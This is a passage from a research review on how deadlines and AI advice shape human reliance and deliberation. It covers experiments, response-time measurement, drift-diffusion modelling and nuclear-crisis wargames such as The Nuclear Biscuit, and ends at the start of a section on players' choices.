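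Across all images, the countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when people worked alone and from 11.7 to 12.2 when they had AI. Any extra reliance on the AI therefore did no visible harm overall, even though the AI was accurate on only about half of the images.

*Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used much longer time limits. Forty freelance programmers built small web applications with AI tools of their choice, half within one hour and half within four. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many steps each person would have needed without AI, then calculated the share of steps saved. A program that took 150 steps with AI and an estimated 250 without it would score (250 − 150) ÷ 250 = 0.4. The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Programmers with one hour reused AI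 output directly in 25.6 percent of their interactions with the tools, compared with 11.9 percent for those with four hours.

Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from the outset that time pressure increases reliance, which weakens their result as evidence for that claim. They wanted to validate the new score, and they reasoned that a good measure of reliance should be higher under the shorter limit because earlier research had established the effect. The studies they cite for this include the face-matching experiment and an earlier report of the pathology experiment, neither of which found a significant increase in how often people accepted wrong advice. Several other measures, including the share of code that came from AI and how demanding people found the work, did not differ significantly between the two limits. The four-hour group took only slightly more steps than the one-hour group, 176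 compared with 150, so many of its members may have had time to spare.

In a 2009 study of missile-strike planning, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

### Advice before or after a first answer

A person who sees advice immediately may never form an independent opinion. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this matters more when people are in a hurry. Participants used a set of rules to choose medicines for imaginary sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a valid but second-best one 20 percent, and a wrong one 20 percent. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the puzzle. Others answered first, then saw it and could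 revise their answer. Under time pressure, participants had a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. A timer turned red when the time ran out, but they could carry on.

The first experiment had 159 participants, who worked in five-minute shifts with and without timers. When advice came first, they matched 51 percent of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations without a timer and 56 percent with one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). Participants who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed, so the untimed shifts were a poor baseline. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either entirely with a timer or entirely without one.

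| Matched a wrong or second-best recommendation | No timer | Timer |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, advice first | 51% | 56% |
| First experiment, own answer first | 37% | 42% |
| Second experiment, advice first | 41% | 59% |
| Second experiment, own answer first | 36% | 44% |

In the second experiment, the timer significantly increased overreliance when advice came first, by 18 points. When people answered before seeing the advice, the increase was 8 points. Answering first may therefore offer some protection against haste, but the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that the order of advice changes the effect of time pressure. A third group got advice first on some puzzles, afterwards on others and not at all on the rest. Its overreliance did not rise under the timer (50 percent without it and 44 percent with it).

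The overreliance figures also overstate the harm. Half of the AI's poor recommendations were valid treatments, and accepting one may be sensible when more patients are waiting. On a measure that gave half credit for a second-best medicine, the scores of people without AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51 under the timer. The scores of people who saw the AI's advice before answering fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, so the AI's benefit roughly doubled under time pressure. These people took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 55 for those who had to answer before seeing the advice, and the two groups were similarly accurate.

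The best order for automated advice and human assessment was different in luggage screening. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of bags. The aid's advice came before the image in one experiment and after it in the other. The aid reduced the negative effects of time pressure on performance only when its advice followed the person's own assessment. Even then, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

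*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) provides the strongest contrary evidence. It separately varied the time people had to study a problem before answering and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's suggestion. People were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time to reconsider. The effect of shortening the initial study time depended on the task. Most other experiments set a time limit that covered both stages or only the first, so they could not have revealed this difference.

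Cao and colleagues' result seems to conflict with *From 911 to Hospital*, which describes people as following advice less blindly when they have enough time after receiving it. Both could be right, because someone with time to think may accept more of the good advice and less of the bad.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) contrast Cao's experiment with one by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicting students' performance saw an AI prediction at the start. Those with more time moved further from the AI's wrong predictions. In both experiments, hurried people stayed closer to the first answer, whether it was the AI's or their own.

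### Why hurry might change reliance

One possible mechanism is that people check less. A luggage screener with five seconds may accept a "no threat" verdict after looking at only part of the bag. If so, people under a short limit should inspect less evidence and miss errors that a longer inspection would have revealed. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured inspection directly by having 45 participants uncover each X-ray image with a small movable window. When a bag contained no weapon, people uncovered less of it with a 5-second limit than with a 10-second one, and less with an aid than without.

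But the two effects did not compound, and Rieger and colleagues found no sign that people relied more on the aid when they had less time. Their aid was right 85 percent of the time, and participants were slightly more accurate without it (88.3 percent) than with it (86.3 percent), so they had little reason to rely on it. Reduced checking also can't explain why people in the face-matching task deferred to the system, because the photographs had already disappeared when its answer arrived.

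Another mechanism is stopping early. Psychologists who study anchoring, the pull of the first number or suggestion a person meets, think that people begin there and adjust step by step as they consider other information. Someone short of time makes fewer adjustments:

*estimate = starting point + share of the distance covered × (destination − starting point)*

Suppose an AI estimates an 80 percent chance of an attack, while an officer using only the raw data would estimate 20 percent (both figures are invented). If the officer sees the AI's figure first and adjusts halfway toward 20 percent, the final estimate is 50 percent. With less time, the officer might adjust only a quarter of the way, to 65 percent. If the officer starts from 20 percent and then sees the AI's figure, adjusting halfway also gives 50 percent, but adjusting a quarter of the way gives 35 percent. Less time therefore increases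 the AI's influence when its advice comes first and reduces it when the officer's own judgment comes first.

This account fits the experiments by Rastogi and Cao. It fits Swaroop's less well, because people who answered before seeing the AI's advice did not rely on it less under the timer, and may have relied on it more. However, the timer rushed their first answers as well as their reconsideration, and people may be more willing to abandon an answer they gave in a rush.

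The remaining explanation is that a short limit makes the task harder to do alone. People then make more mistakes, disagree more often with an accurate machine and feel less confident in themselves, so they follow it more without trusting it more. Anything else that made the task harder, such as a blurred image, should have the same effect, and a deadline should make little difference in an easy task. The null result with the easier faces fits this explanation, and so does the role of confidence in the second face-matching experiment. When the machine was right, people changed their answer to match its verdict in 30 percent of the trials where they had been guessing, but in only 6.7 percent of those where they had felt sure. When it was wrong, the figures were 33 and 6.7 percent. More experienced pathologists also tended to rely less on the AI.

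These explanations call for different remedies. If people check the advice too little, they need time after receiving it and continued access to the evidence. If they adjust too little from the first suggestion, it may help to have them record their own judgment before they see the machine's. If the task is too hard in the time allowed, they are right to rely more on a good machine, and the priority is to make it accurate.

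An experiment could separate the explanations by keeping the evidence on the screen, assigning time limits independently before and after the advice, and recording what people look at. Cao and colleagues came closest to this design by using two separate limits. Yunshu Cao (2026) registered a trial, *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, that will vary the difficulty of the task and the correctness of the advice. It should test the harder-task explanation without a time limit.

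Counting changed answers also misses some of a machine's influence. An officer who wrongly suspects an attack may receive a wrong assessment that agrees, and its effect won't show up as a changed answer. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) studies this kind of false confirmation among pathologists working under time pressure.

### Applying the results to a nuclear warning

The order of advice probably carries over best to crisis decisions. Software in a warning system could process the sensor data before a president has heard of an alarm, so the president would probably receive an assessment before forming any opinion. Swaroop and colleagues found their clearest increase in overreliance when the advice came first. Warning crews, who look at radar tracks themselves, could record a judgment before seeing the advice, but this would take longer. In the alien task, it added 14 seconds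 per decision under the timer.

The form of the advice probably matters too. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (2020), participants answered medical questions unaided and then with a literature search system. Their scores rose by 28.6 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10.3 points under high pressure. A tool that leaves the user to find the answer helps much less when time is short, whereas ready-made recommendations helped more under time pressure in the alien task. A president with a few minutes may therefore gain little from a display that needs exploring and rely heavily on one that shows a recommendation. But showing more of the machine's reasoning need not slow people down. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), people who saw more of the reasoning used the automation more accurately and reached correct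 decisions faster.

Most of the time limits were seconds long, as in the military experiment by Salatino and colleagues, which found no effect of the deadline on attack rates. For example, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) gave participants 12 or 25 seconds to choose a crewless vehicle for a mission. The alien puzzles, at roughly a minute each, are closer in length to a launch decision, and the programming task resembles a slower crisis.

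People in these experiments made the same kind of decision many times, up to 240 in the 2021 luggage study, so they could settle into a routine and learn how far to trust the machine. Warning crews gain some of this experience from exercises and false alarms, but a president would face a real launch decision for the first time. The carryover in Swaroop's first experiment shows that practice under pressure can change how people work later, so an average over many trials may not accurately predict how people make their first decision.

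A president could not have an accuracy figure as trustworthy as the 92.3 percent in the face-matching task, because there are no real nuclear attacks on which to test the software. The same accuracy would also be less useful for detecting attacks, because they are rare, whereas half of the face pairs were genuine matches. Suppose a system assesses 1,000 alarms, of which one is a real attack, and is right 92.3 percent of the time about real and false alarms alike. It will probably recognize the real attack, but it will also classify about 77 of the 999 false alarms as attacks, so only about 1 percent of its attack verdicts will be correct. Deferring to the machine under time pressure improved scores in the face-matching task, but it would be disastrous here.

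Feedback also differs. The luggage screeners in the 2021 study learned their percentage of correct answers after every block of 60 bags. A crew that rejects a false alarm learns within minutes that no missile has arrived, but a president who launches on one would learn of the mistake only after the missiles had left.

The stakes in these experiments were low, and the two kinds of error usually carried the same penalty. Swaroop and colleagues paid people seven dollars, with a three-dollar bonus for the best performer in each group. Such studies can't test Tao's suggestion that enormous stakes might make people more careful. Time pressure doesn't always make people more likely to raise the alarm. In the 2021 luggage study, the shorter limit reduced accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on bags that contained a weapon and 4.0 points on bags that didn't. Some of that difference may come from the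 scoring, because Rieger and colleagues counted a missed deadline as a judgment that the bag was safe.

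## Response time as a measure of deliberation

To find out whether AI makes people decide sooner when nobody is hurrying them, a researcher has to set no deadline and record how long people take with AI and without it. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann point out in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* (2017) that collecting these times costs almost nothing in a computerized experiment and that participants don't notice it. The times are harder to interpret, since a person may answer sooner because they thought less or because the AI made the problem easier.

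### What a timer records

Survey software can usually record when a person first clicks on a page, when they last click and when they leave it. Programs written for a particular experiment can log the time of every action. Suppose a page shows an officer an AI's assessment of a missile warning. After 40 seconds the officer clicks to open the radar track. At 90 seconds they select "real attack", at 210 seconds they change this to "false alarm", and at 220 seconds they submit the answer. The survey software would record the first click at 40 seconds and the submission at 220, but only the full log would show that the officer first chose an answer at 90 seconds and changed it two minutes later. Even the log wouldn't show whether the officer spent those two minutes thinking or talking to a colleague.

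A response time includes time spent reading, weighing the evidence, checking the AI's answer, operating the mouse and being distracted. How much of each it includes depends partly on when the clock starts. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) timed decisions in an economic game from the moment the screen appeared until the player clicked "OK", so their times include reading the payoffs and typing a number. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an AI's explanation appeared word by word, and the clock started only after the last word appeared. Some participants may have decided by then, so their recorded times would leave out much of their thinking.

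Researchers also need to log when the AI's advice appeared. Mastrianni and colleagues tested medical decision support that showed its recommendation at the end of a spoken case description. The recommendation was wrong for 102 decisions, but in 31 of these, participants answered and moved on before it appeared. The times for those 31 decisions therefore don't show how people respond to bad advice.

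Even without a deadline, participants may not feel free to take as long as they like. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann note that recruitment notices usually give the expected length of a study, so participants can infer how long each task should take. Someone who signed up for a 20-minute study may ration their time across the scenarios.

### Skewed times and unfinished decisions

Most response times are short, but a few are very long. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 participants to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each participant judged 15 students, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction. The final decisions took 13.2 seconds on average, but the median was 5.9 seconds, because some people spent several minutes on a single case.

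With data like these, the choice of average can determine the conclusion:

| Five decision times in seconds (all invented) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI: 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 10 | 10 | 9.6 |
| With AI: 3, 4, 5, 6, 120 | 27.6 | 5 | 8.5 |

AI nearly tripled the mean decision time but halved the median. The geometric mean, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the times and converting back, fell by about 12 percent. Many researchers analyze logarithms because this reduces the influence of any one very long time and gives results as ratios. In Spillner's analysis, for example, a written explanation added 1.381 to the natural logarithm of the decision time, which multiplied the time by e^1.381, or about 4.

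Which average to use depends on the purpose. The median describes a typical decision, but the 120-second decision might matter most in a missile warning. If the limit were one minute, one person in five would have run out of time with AI, while nobody would have without it.

Researchers often remove extreme response times before analysis. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* excluded times at least three standard deviations from the mean, which removed 1.85 percent of the data. This rule cannot exclude anything from a group of ten or fewer response times, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation. It also rarely catches people who click without reading. In Spillner's study, for example, the standard deviation was 29.5 seconds, so a time even one standard deviation below the mean would be negative.

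Trimming long response times can also discard the behavior researchers want to study. A participant who took 120 seconds may have taken a break, or may have noticed a flaw in the AI's assessment and looked into it.

A deadline causes a different problem by cutting off the slowest decisions. Statisticians call a time censored when the researcher knows only that it would have exceeded the limit, say 30 seconds. Recording it as 30 seconds makes the average too short, and dropping it makes the average shorter still. Methods developed for medical trials, in which some patients are still alive when the study ends, can use this partial information. The median is also unaffected, provided fewer than half the participants run out of time. These corrections require the number of missed deadlines, which Salatino and colleagues did not report for the drone task.

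Dropping unfinished decisions can distort average times as well as choices. An AI that helps slow people finish within the limit may raise the recorded average, because their long times are now included.

### Two ways to halve a decision time

Psychologists often describe quick choices between two options with the drift-diffusion model. For example, an operator might have to judge whether a radar track is a missile or a false alarm. In the model, each moment brings more evidence, some of it misleading, and the operator keeps a running total that starts at zero. The operator answers correctly if the total reaches an upper bound, +*a*, first and wrongly if it reaches a lower bound, −*a*, first. The drift, *v*, is the average speed at which the total moves toward the correct answer, and *s* is the amount of random noise in the evidence. A more cautious operator has a larger *a* because they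 require more evidence before answering.

Srivastava, Holmes and Simen (2016), in *Explicit moments of decision times for single- and double-threshold drift-diffusion processes*, give formulas for the results, here in slightly different notation:

*accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−2av/s²))*

*mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av/s²)*

The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input increases from 0. In this example, *s* is 1 throughout, and the operator without AI has *v* = 0.5 and *a* = 1. Accuracy is then 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1), or 73 percent, and the mean time is 2 × tanh(0.5), or 0.92, in arbitrary units.

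| | Drift *v* | Bound *a* | Mean time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 73% |
| AI improves the evidence | 2 | 1 | 0.48 | 98% |
| AI makes the operator less cautious | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 67% |

AI could therefore halve the decision time in two ways. It might pick out the important features of a cluttered display, so that the operator gathers the same amount of evidence sooner. Or it might lead the operator to decide on less evidence. Timing alone gives 0.48 in both cases, but accuracy rises in the first and falls in the second.

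Checking accuracy doesn't fully solve the problem, because advice could also shift the starting point. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026), a proposal without experimental data, suggests that people who are used to fluent AI answers begin close to accepting them. Suppose advice moves the operator's starting total three-fifths of the way toward the bound it recommends, and leaves *v* at 0.5 and *a* at 1. When the advice is right, the mean time is 0.49 and accuracy is 92 percent. When it is wrong, the mean time is 0.73 and accuracy is 38 percent. With an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, the overall mean time is 0.54 and overall accuracy is 81 percent. The operator appears faster and more accurate than without AI, although the evidence is no better and the operator is more likely than not to accept the advice when it is wrong. To detect this, researchers have to analyze decisions made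 with right and wrong advice separately.

In the model, one way deadlines may work is by lowering people's bounds. In *The dynamics of competition and decision-making*, people set higher bounds when they had more time remaining. A president who learns that only two minutes are left might similarly accept weaker evidence, whatever the AI does.

The model is a poor fit for a launch decision because its formulas assume a steady flow of evidence, whereas a president can ask a question that changes what evidence arrives. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, which covers reasoning problems that typically took 15 to 35 seconds, also reports that individual differences grow with longer decisions. A decision about nuclear retaliation has no agreed right answer, so researchers can't use accuracy to find out why it was quick. Warning crews are easier to study than presidents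 because there is a right answer to whether an alarm is real.

### Fast choices and easy choices

The claim that people are generous by instinct rested partly on response times, because players who decided quickly gave more. Krajbich and colleagues showed that this pattern depends on the payoffs. They had 175 students play a similar common-pot game three times, and each point a student put in the pot gave each of the four group members 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 points.

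| Return to each member per point | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The quicker players were the selfish ones when generosity was expensive and the generous ones when it was cheap, though the difference in the middle row was not statistically significant. Krajbich and colleagues' explanation is that people choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem almost equally good. In a second game, selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each player preferred the chosen option.

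David Rand, who had helped make the original claim, reached a similar conclusion from seven studies with Evans and Dillon in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (2015). People who gave everything or nothing decided faster than those who gave something in between, and making people feel more torn slowed them down. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but no less torn. In a later review, *Cooperation and decision time* (2018), Evans and Rand distinguish time limits set by an experimenter from the time people choose to take. Someone who decides quickly under a deadline may have had to cut their thinking short, whereas without a deadline they may simply have found the choice easy.

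The same caution applies to a leader with an AI adviser. If the AI reports that a faulty sensor caused the alarm, and the backup sensor shows nothing, a president might reasonably dismiss the alarm in 20 seconds. Another president might spend five minutes on a different alarm because the evidence is evenly balanced. The difference in time would reveal little about which president was more careful.

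Response times are more informative when the researcher controls how much the evidence conflicts. Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016), replying to Krajbich and colleagues, cite experiments with puzzles such as one in which Paul comes from a group that is 99.5 percent nurses but sounds like a doctor. People took about five seconds longer when the two clues conflicted than when they agreed, even if they gave the stereotyped answer. Pennycook and colleagues argue that the delay shows that people noticed the conflict.

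An experimenter could do the same with a missile warning by giving some participants an AI assessment that matches the sensor data and others one of equal length that contradicts it. If both groups took equally long, the second group probably hadn't noticed the contradiction. Experts doing real work have shown some sign of slowing down when advice is wrong. In *World of ScoreCraft* (2025), technologists classified short segments of overnight sleep recordings with the help of recommendations, which saved them about 0.3 seconds per segment, or 13 percent, on conventional recordings. But they took 0.3 seconds longer when a recommendation was wrong than when it was right. That suggests some of them noticed the errors. It doesn't necessarily mean they stopped to check, because a shifted starting point would also slow decisions when the advice is wrong.

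Participants in Spillner's study spent 54 percent as long on the AI's prediction when it agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. Agreement could also keep them from reading closely. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the incorrect answer in the AI's explanation of its prediction about one student. The AI had agreed with everyone who saw this explanation, and 87 percent of them did not follow the instruction. An officer's mistake about a warning would be easiest to miss if the AI made the same mistake.

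### Faster with AI, slower with higher stakes

In experiments that directly compare decisions made with and without AI, people have often decided faster with it. *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) studied this and whether people take more care when the stakes are higher. Participants examined "X-rays" of imaginary creatures made of blocks for symptoms of an invented bone disease. They diagnosed 40 creatures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with an AI's recommendation, which was right for 28 and wrong for 12. Johnson recruited 60 people online and analyzed data from 52.

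Chance determined the stakes. The 24 people in the low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they would lose some of a £1.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 75 percent. The 28 in the raised-stakes group read that it was life-threatening, saw a warning on the screen, and could lose some of a £4.50 bonus if they fell below 90 percent. (Johnson later paid everyone the full £4.50.)

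Both groups decided faster in the AI phase than alone, by at least 0.44 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. Practice could explain some or all of this, because participants always worked alone first. By the time the AI appeared, they had made 40 diagnoses and seen every X-ray, although people in pilot tests hadn't realized the images repeated. In *Intrinsic Learning Rather than External Difficulty Dominates Decision Performance*, the drift generally rose from one block of trials to the next, so practice alone can speed up decisions. Habit can do the same, as when Swaroop's participants stayed fast after the timer was gone. A third group that diagnosed the creatures twice without AI would have shown how much of the speed-up was due to the AI.

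With AI support, the raised-stakes group took longer than the low-stakes group, again by 0.44 standard deviations. Practice can't explain this difference, since both groups had the same amount of it. The comparison is the closest available test of Tao's suggestion that enormous stakes might make people more careful, though a £3 difference in a bonus is far smaller than the stakes of a nuclear war. It is also unclear what slowed people down, because the money, the accuracy target and the description of the disease all changed together, and the two groups still rated the task as equally important.

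The raised-stakes group took longer but still gave the wrong diagnosis more often when the AI was wrong. Johnson concludes that they increasingly deferred to wrong advice as they took longer, but the published estimates suggest a weaker conclusion. In cases where a person had been right alone and the AI was wrong, each additional standard deviation of decision time multiplied the low-stakes group's odds of sticking with the right answer by 3.09. For the raised-stakes group, the multiplier was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 0.99, so taking longer made practically no difference. People also chose how long to take and may have spent longer on the most confusing images, so even the low-stakes result doesn't show that longer thought would help someone resist bad advice.

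Two other experiments resemble the better-evidence case in the drift-diffusion example, because people became faster and more accurate. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (2025), about 30 people did a word-guessing task better and more quickly with AI help. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, which is closer to military work, participants had to identify a hostile ship and could keep gathering information before answering. With a decision aid, they were more accurate and took an average of 15.9 steps, compared with 20.0 without it. They gathered less evidence, but the aid evidently provided useful information. Neither result rules out a shifted starting point, since an aid that is usually right can raise average accuracy among people who rarely question it.

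### When AI makes decisions longer

Explanations are the clearest case of AI features lengthening decisions. Spillner and colleagues found that participants spent 1.9 times as long on their final decision when the AI highlighted the important data as when it gave only a prediction. They spent 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a written explanation. Spillner and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the time it takes to read a text or find the relevant part of a chart. They also tested the charts and texts in a later round with a different AI model, so the format was not the only thing that changed.

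Longer decisions were no more accurate. People were right 75.1 percent of the time when they made the final decision in under two seconds, and 66.8 percent when they took more than 20. They probably took longest over the hardest cases, so the difference doesn't show that the extra time did harm. The written explanations made people more willing to change their answers, but people with no previous experience of AI changed them almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3 percent) as when it was right (76.7 percent). A commander with a written explanation might take four times as long to decide and be no better at recognizing a false alarm.

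In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, response times differed across the four conditions (p = 0.03), mainly because people were much slower after the most persuasive explanations. Reading time is less likely to account for the slowdown here, because the clock started after the explanation had finished appearing. People may have been resisting the argument or rereading it. Times in the persuasive conditions varied so widely that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

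Labeling advice as coming from an AI can also slow people down. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed people X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken. The advice supposedly came from an AI in one half of each experiment and from people in the other, and the order varied between participants to control for practice effects. In the first experiment, the 46 participants responded 90 milliseconds faster to advice from "other participants" than to advice from the AI. In the second, another 46 responded 47 milliseconds faster to advice from "radiologists" than to advice from the AI.

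van Maanen and colleagues fitted a relative of the drift-diffusion model to the answers and times together. They concluded that people were more cautious about AI advice, requiring more evidence before they agreed or disagreed, and that evidence accumulated equally fast whichever source they saw. The support for this is fairly strong in the first experiment but weak in the second. There, the estimated probability that people set a higher bound for the AI was between 31 and 83 percent, depending on the type of decision, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The general tendency to agree with advice was also 5 to 30 times larger than the effect of the AI label.

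The delay was less than a tenth of a second. The comparison was between two kinds of adviser, so it doesn't show that people take longer with AI advice than with none.

### Following the decision as it happens

Researchers can learn more about deliberation by recording what people do during the response time. For example, they can put some of the information behind buttons and log which buttons people press. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), participants chose a crewless vehicle for each of a series of missions, with advice from an automated recommender. In one condition, they could choose on each mission to open a fuller account of how the recommender had compared the vehicles. They opened it on 41 percent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult, but no more often when the penalty for a mistake was larger.

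When Tatasciore and colleagues chose which account people saw, people decided faster with the fuller account than with the basic one, but no more accurately. The written explanations in Spillner's study instead lengthened decisions. The layout may matter, since the vehicle display showed the recommender's comparison as a table and bar graphs beside the raw data.

The order in which people open information can show whether they compared the options, which response time alone can't. An officer who reads everything about a limited strike and then chooses it may never have considered waiting. One who checks the expected casualties for each option in turn has at least compared them on casualties. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann report that people under time pressure look at less information, look at it faster, and tend to compare options on a few features instead of examining each option fully.

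People can open a page without reading it. An eye tracker, a camera that records where a person is looking, can show whether they looked at the sensor data and whether they returned to it after seeing the AI's verdict, but not how they interpreted it. Asking people directly is cheaper. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people agreed with an AI's advice in 50 percent of the cases where they reported using the evidence and 64 percent of the cases where they did not. But they may have looked at the evidence because they already doubted the advice, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that reading the evidence made them more skeptical.

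Participants' ratings of conflict and workload can help to separate difficulty from carelessness. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* reanalyzes an experiment in which 235 Americans rated how conflicted they felt before each decision in a game about trust. A quick decision suggests an easy choice if the person felt little conflict, but if they felt torn, it suggests that something cut their thinking short. Across their experiments with the vehicle task, Tatasciore and colleagues found that fuller information about the recommender's reasoning reduced perceived workload and made decisions faster and more accurate. These results fit an easier task better than they fit people rushing.

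Changes of mind are the most direct evidence that something in the deliberation affected the decision. When the AI disagreed with them, Spillner's participants switched to its answer in 48 percent of cases where it was right and 34 percent where it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. Researchers can also ask for provisional answers throughout a decision. If an officer's estimate of the chance of an attack moves to the AI's figure after ten seconds and stays there for four minutes, those four minutes probably added little.

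However, asking for provisional answers may change the decision. The longer Spillner's participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to abandon it. Spillner and colleagues suspect that people become attached to a choice they have thought through. An officer who has to enter an estimate every 30 seconds may start defending the first one. A researcher could test this by asking only half the officers for provisional estimates and comparing the two groups' final decisions.

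## Wargames and crisis simulations with human players

A president facing a missile warning would probably discuss it with advisers, but most experiments on machine advice test one person at a screen, often for only seconds. A wargame, in which players make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences, can involve an hour of group debate. Researchers can listen to the debate and learn things about deliberation that they couldn't learn from response times. But players may get through a simulated three-day crisis in an afternoon, which makes it harder to say how long they had to decide.

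### Three clocks

*Story time* is the time that passes for the characters in the scenario. *Time per move* is the real time that the organizers allow for a turn. *Time used* is the real time that players take to decide, as in other experiments. For example, a game might give players one hour (time per move) to decide what a government does over three days (story time), and a team might decide in 20 minutes (time used).

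The relation between story time and real time is a simple ratio:

*story minutes per real minute = story time covered by the move ÷ time allowed for the move*

A one-hour move can represent very different amounts of story time. The last column of the table shows the result a researcher would get by converting five minutes of discussion saved by an AI adviser into story time.

| A one-hour move covers | Story minutes per real minute | Five minutes saved would become |
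|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 0.1 | 30 seconds |
| 1 hour | 1 | 5 minutes |
| 3 days | 72 | 6 hours |

The conversion from game time to crisis time is arithmetically correct but a poor guide to a real crisis. A leader with three days can sleep, call allies and wait for new satellite images, but players whose hour represents those three days cannot. In a slow-motion game, where an hour represents six minutes, players have time for checks that a real president would have to skip. Such a game can show which questions people want to ask about a machine's warning, but not whether they would have time to ask them after a missile launch.

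Many wargames also don't penalize delay. If the story moves forward by three days however long the players talk, a team that decides in ten minutes gains no advantage in the game. In the naval game by Parakh and Feigh, by contrast, the battle continued while the player thought. A fixed schedule also prevents AI from giving leaders more time, because faster analysis doesn't postpone the next event. The organizers could give teams with AI a longer move to represent the minutes saved, but then they would be assuming the benefit they wanted to test.

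It is not obvious when a group has made its decision. In a hypothetical game, one player proposes a limited strike after three minutes, everyone agrees after five, and the team submits its order after fourteen. The team may have spent the last nine minutes wording the order, in which case deliberation ended long before submission, or debating a serious challenge that failed, in which case it deliberated for most of the fourteen minutes. Researchers can tell which happened from a recording of the discussion, but not from the submission time alone.

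### Fifteen minutes as president

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, designed The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation that runs in real time. It is named after the card that carries the president's launch codes. Players take the role of the president during an apparent Russian attack, with no AI to advise them. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, a partner in the project, Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021.

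*'15 minutes to save the world'* (Borger, 2021), a *Guardian* article, gives the fullest account of a session. A siren sounds in the Oval Office, and a military officer takes the player down to an underground situation room. A voice reports that 299 missiles are coming from Russia, probably toward American missile silos, and that an estimated 2 million Americans will die. Meanwhile, a Secret Service officer talks about a helicopter evacuation, and the national security adviser is stuck in traffic. A general points out a digital clock and warns that if the president has not decided when it reaches zero, the United States will lose all its land-based missiles. The military officer then presents three options, the mildest of which would kill between 5 and 15 million Russians and the most severe between 30 and 45 million.

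*A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D'Agostino, 2022) describes a simulation with a 15-minute countdown. The clock showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds when the general pointed it out to Borger, so 2 minutes and 16 seconds had passed before any options appeared. Borger was also struggling to follow the briefing over the siren, and took a few minutes to remember that a president can have it turned off. Borger rejected all three options and ordered retaliation only after the first missiles had landed and proved the attack real. During the last few minutes of the countdown, Borger froze, unable to think of anything else to do. A measure of available time would include those minutes, even though Borger was hardly deliberating.

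Both the clock and the staff hurry the player. A voice tells anyone who hesitates, "Mr. President, I need your guidance!", and an aide asked Borger how a president who failed to respond could face the country. These prompts resemble what Blair called jamming, the pressure that the launch procedure puts on a president. Slower players presumably hear more prompts, so a player's own pace affects how much pressure the simulation applies. Weiner and Kütt could separate the effect of the prompts from that of the deadline by running the same 15 minutes with a silent staff.

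In the 1960s the political scientist Charles Hermann treated short decision time, surprise, and a threat to important goals as the defining features of a crisis, and he varied decision time in simulations with human players. The Nuclear Biscuit combines all three features. Measuring the effect of each would take up to eight versions, covering every combination of high or low threat, surprise or forewarning, and a short or long deadline. Even one additional version, in which players decided calmly about the same 299 missiles over a day, would provide a useful comparison.

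### What the players chose

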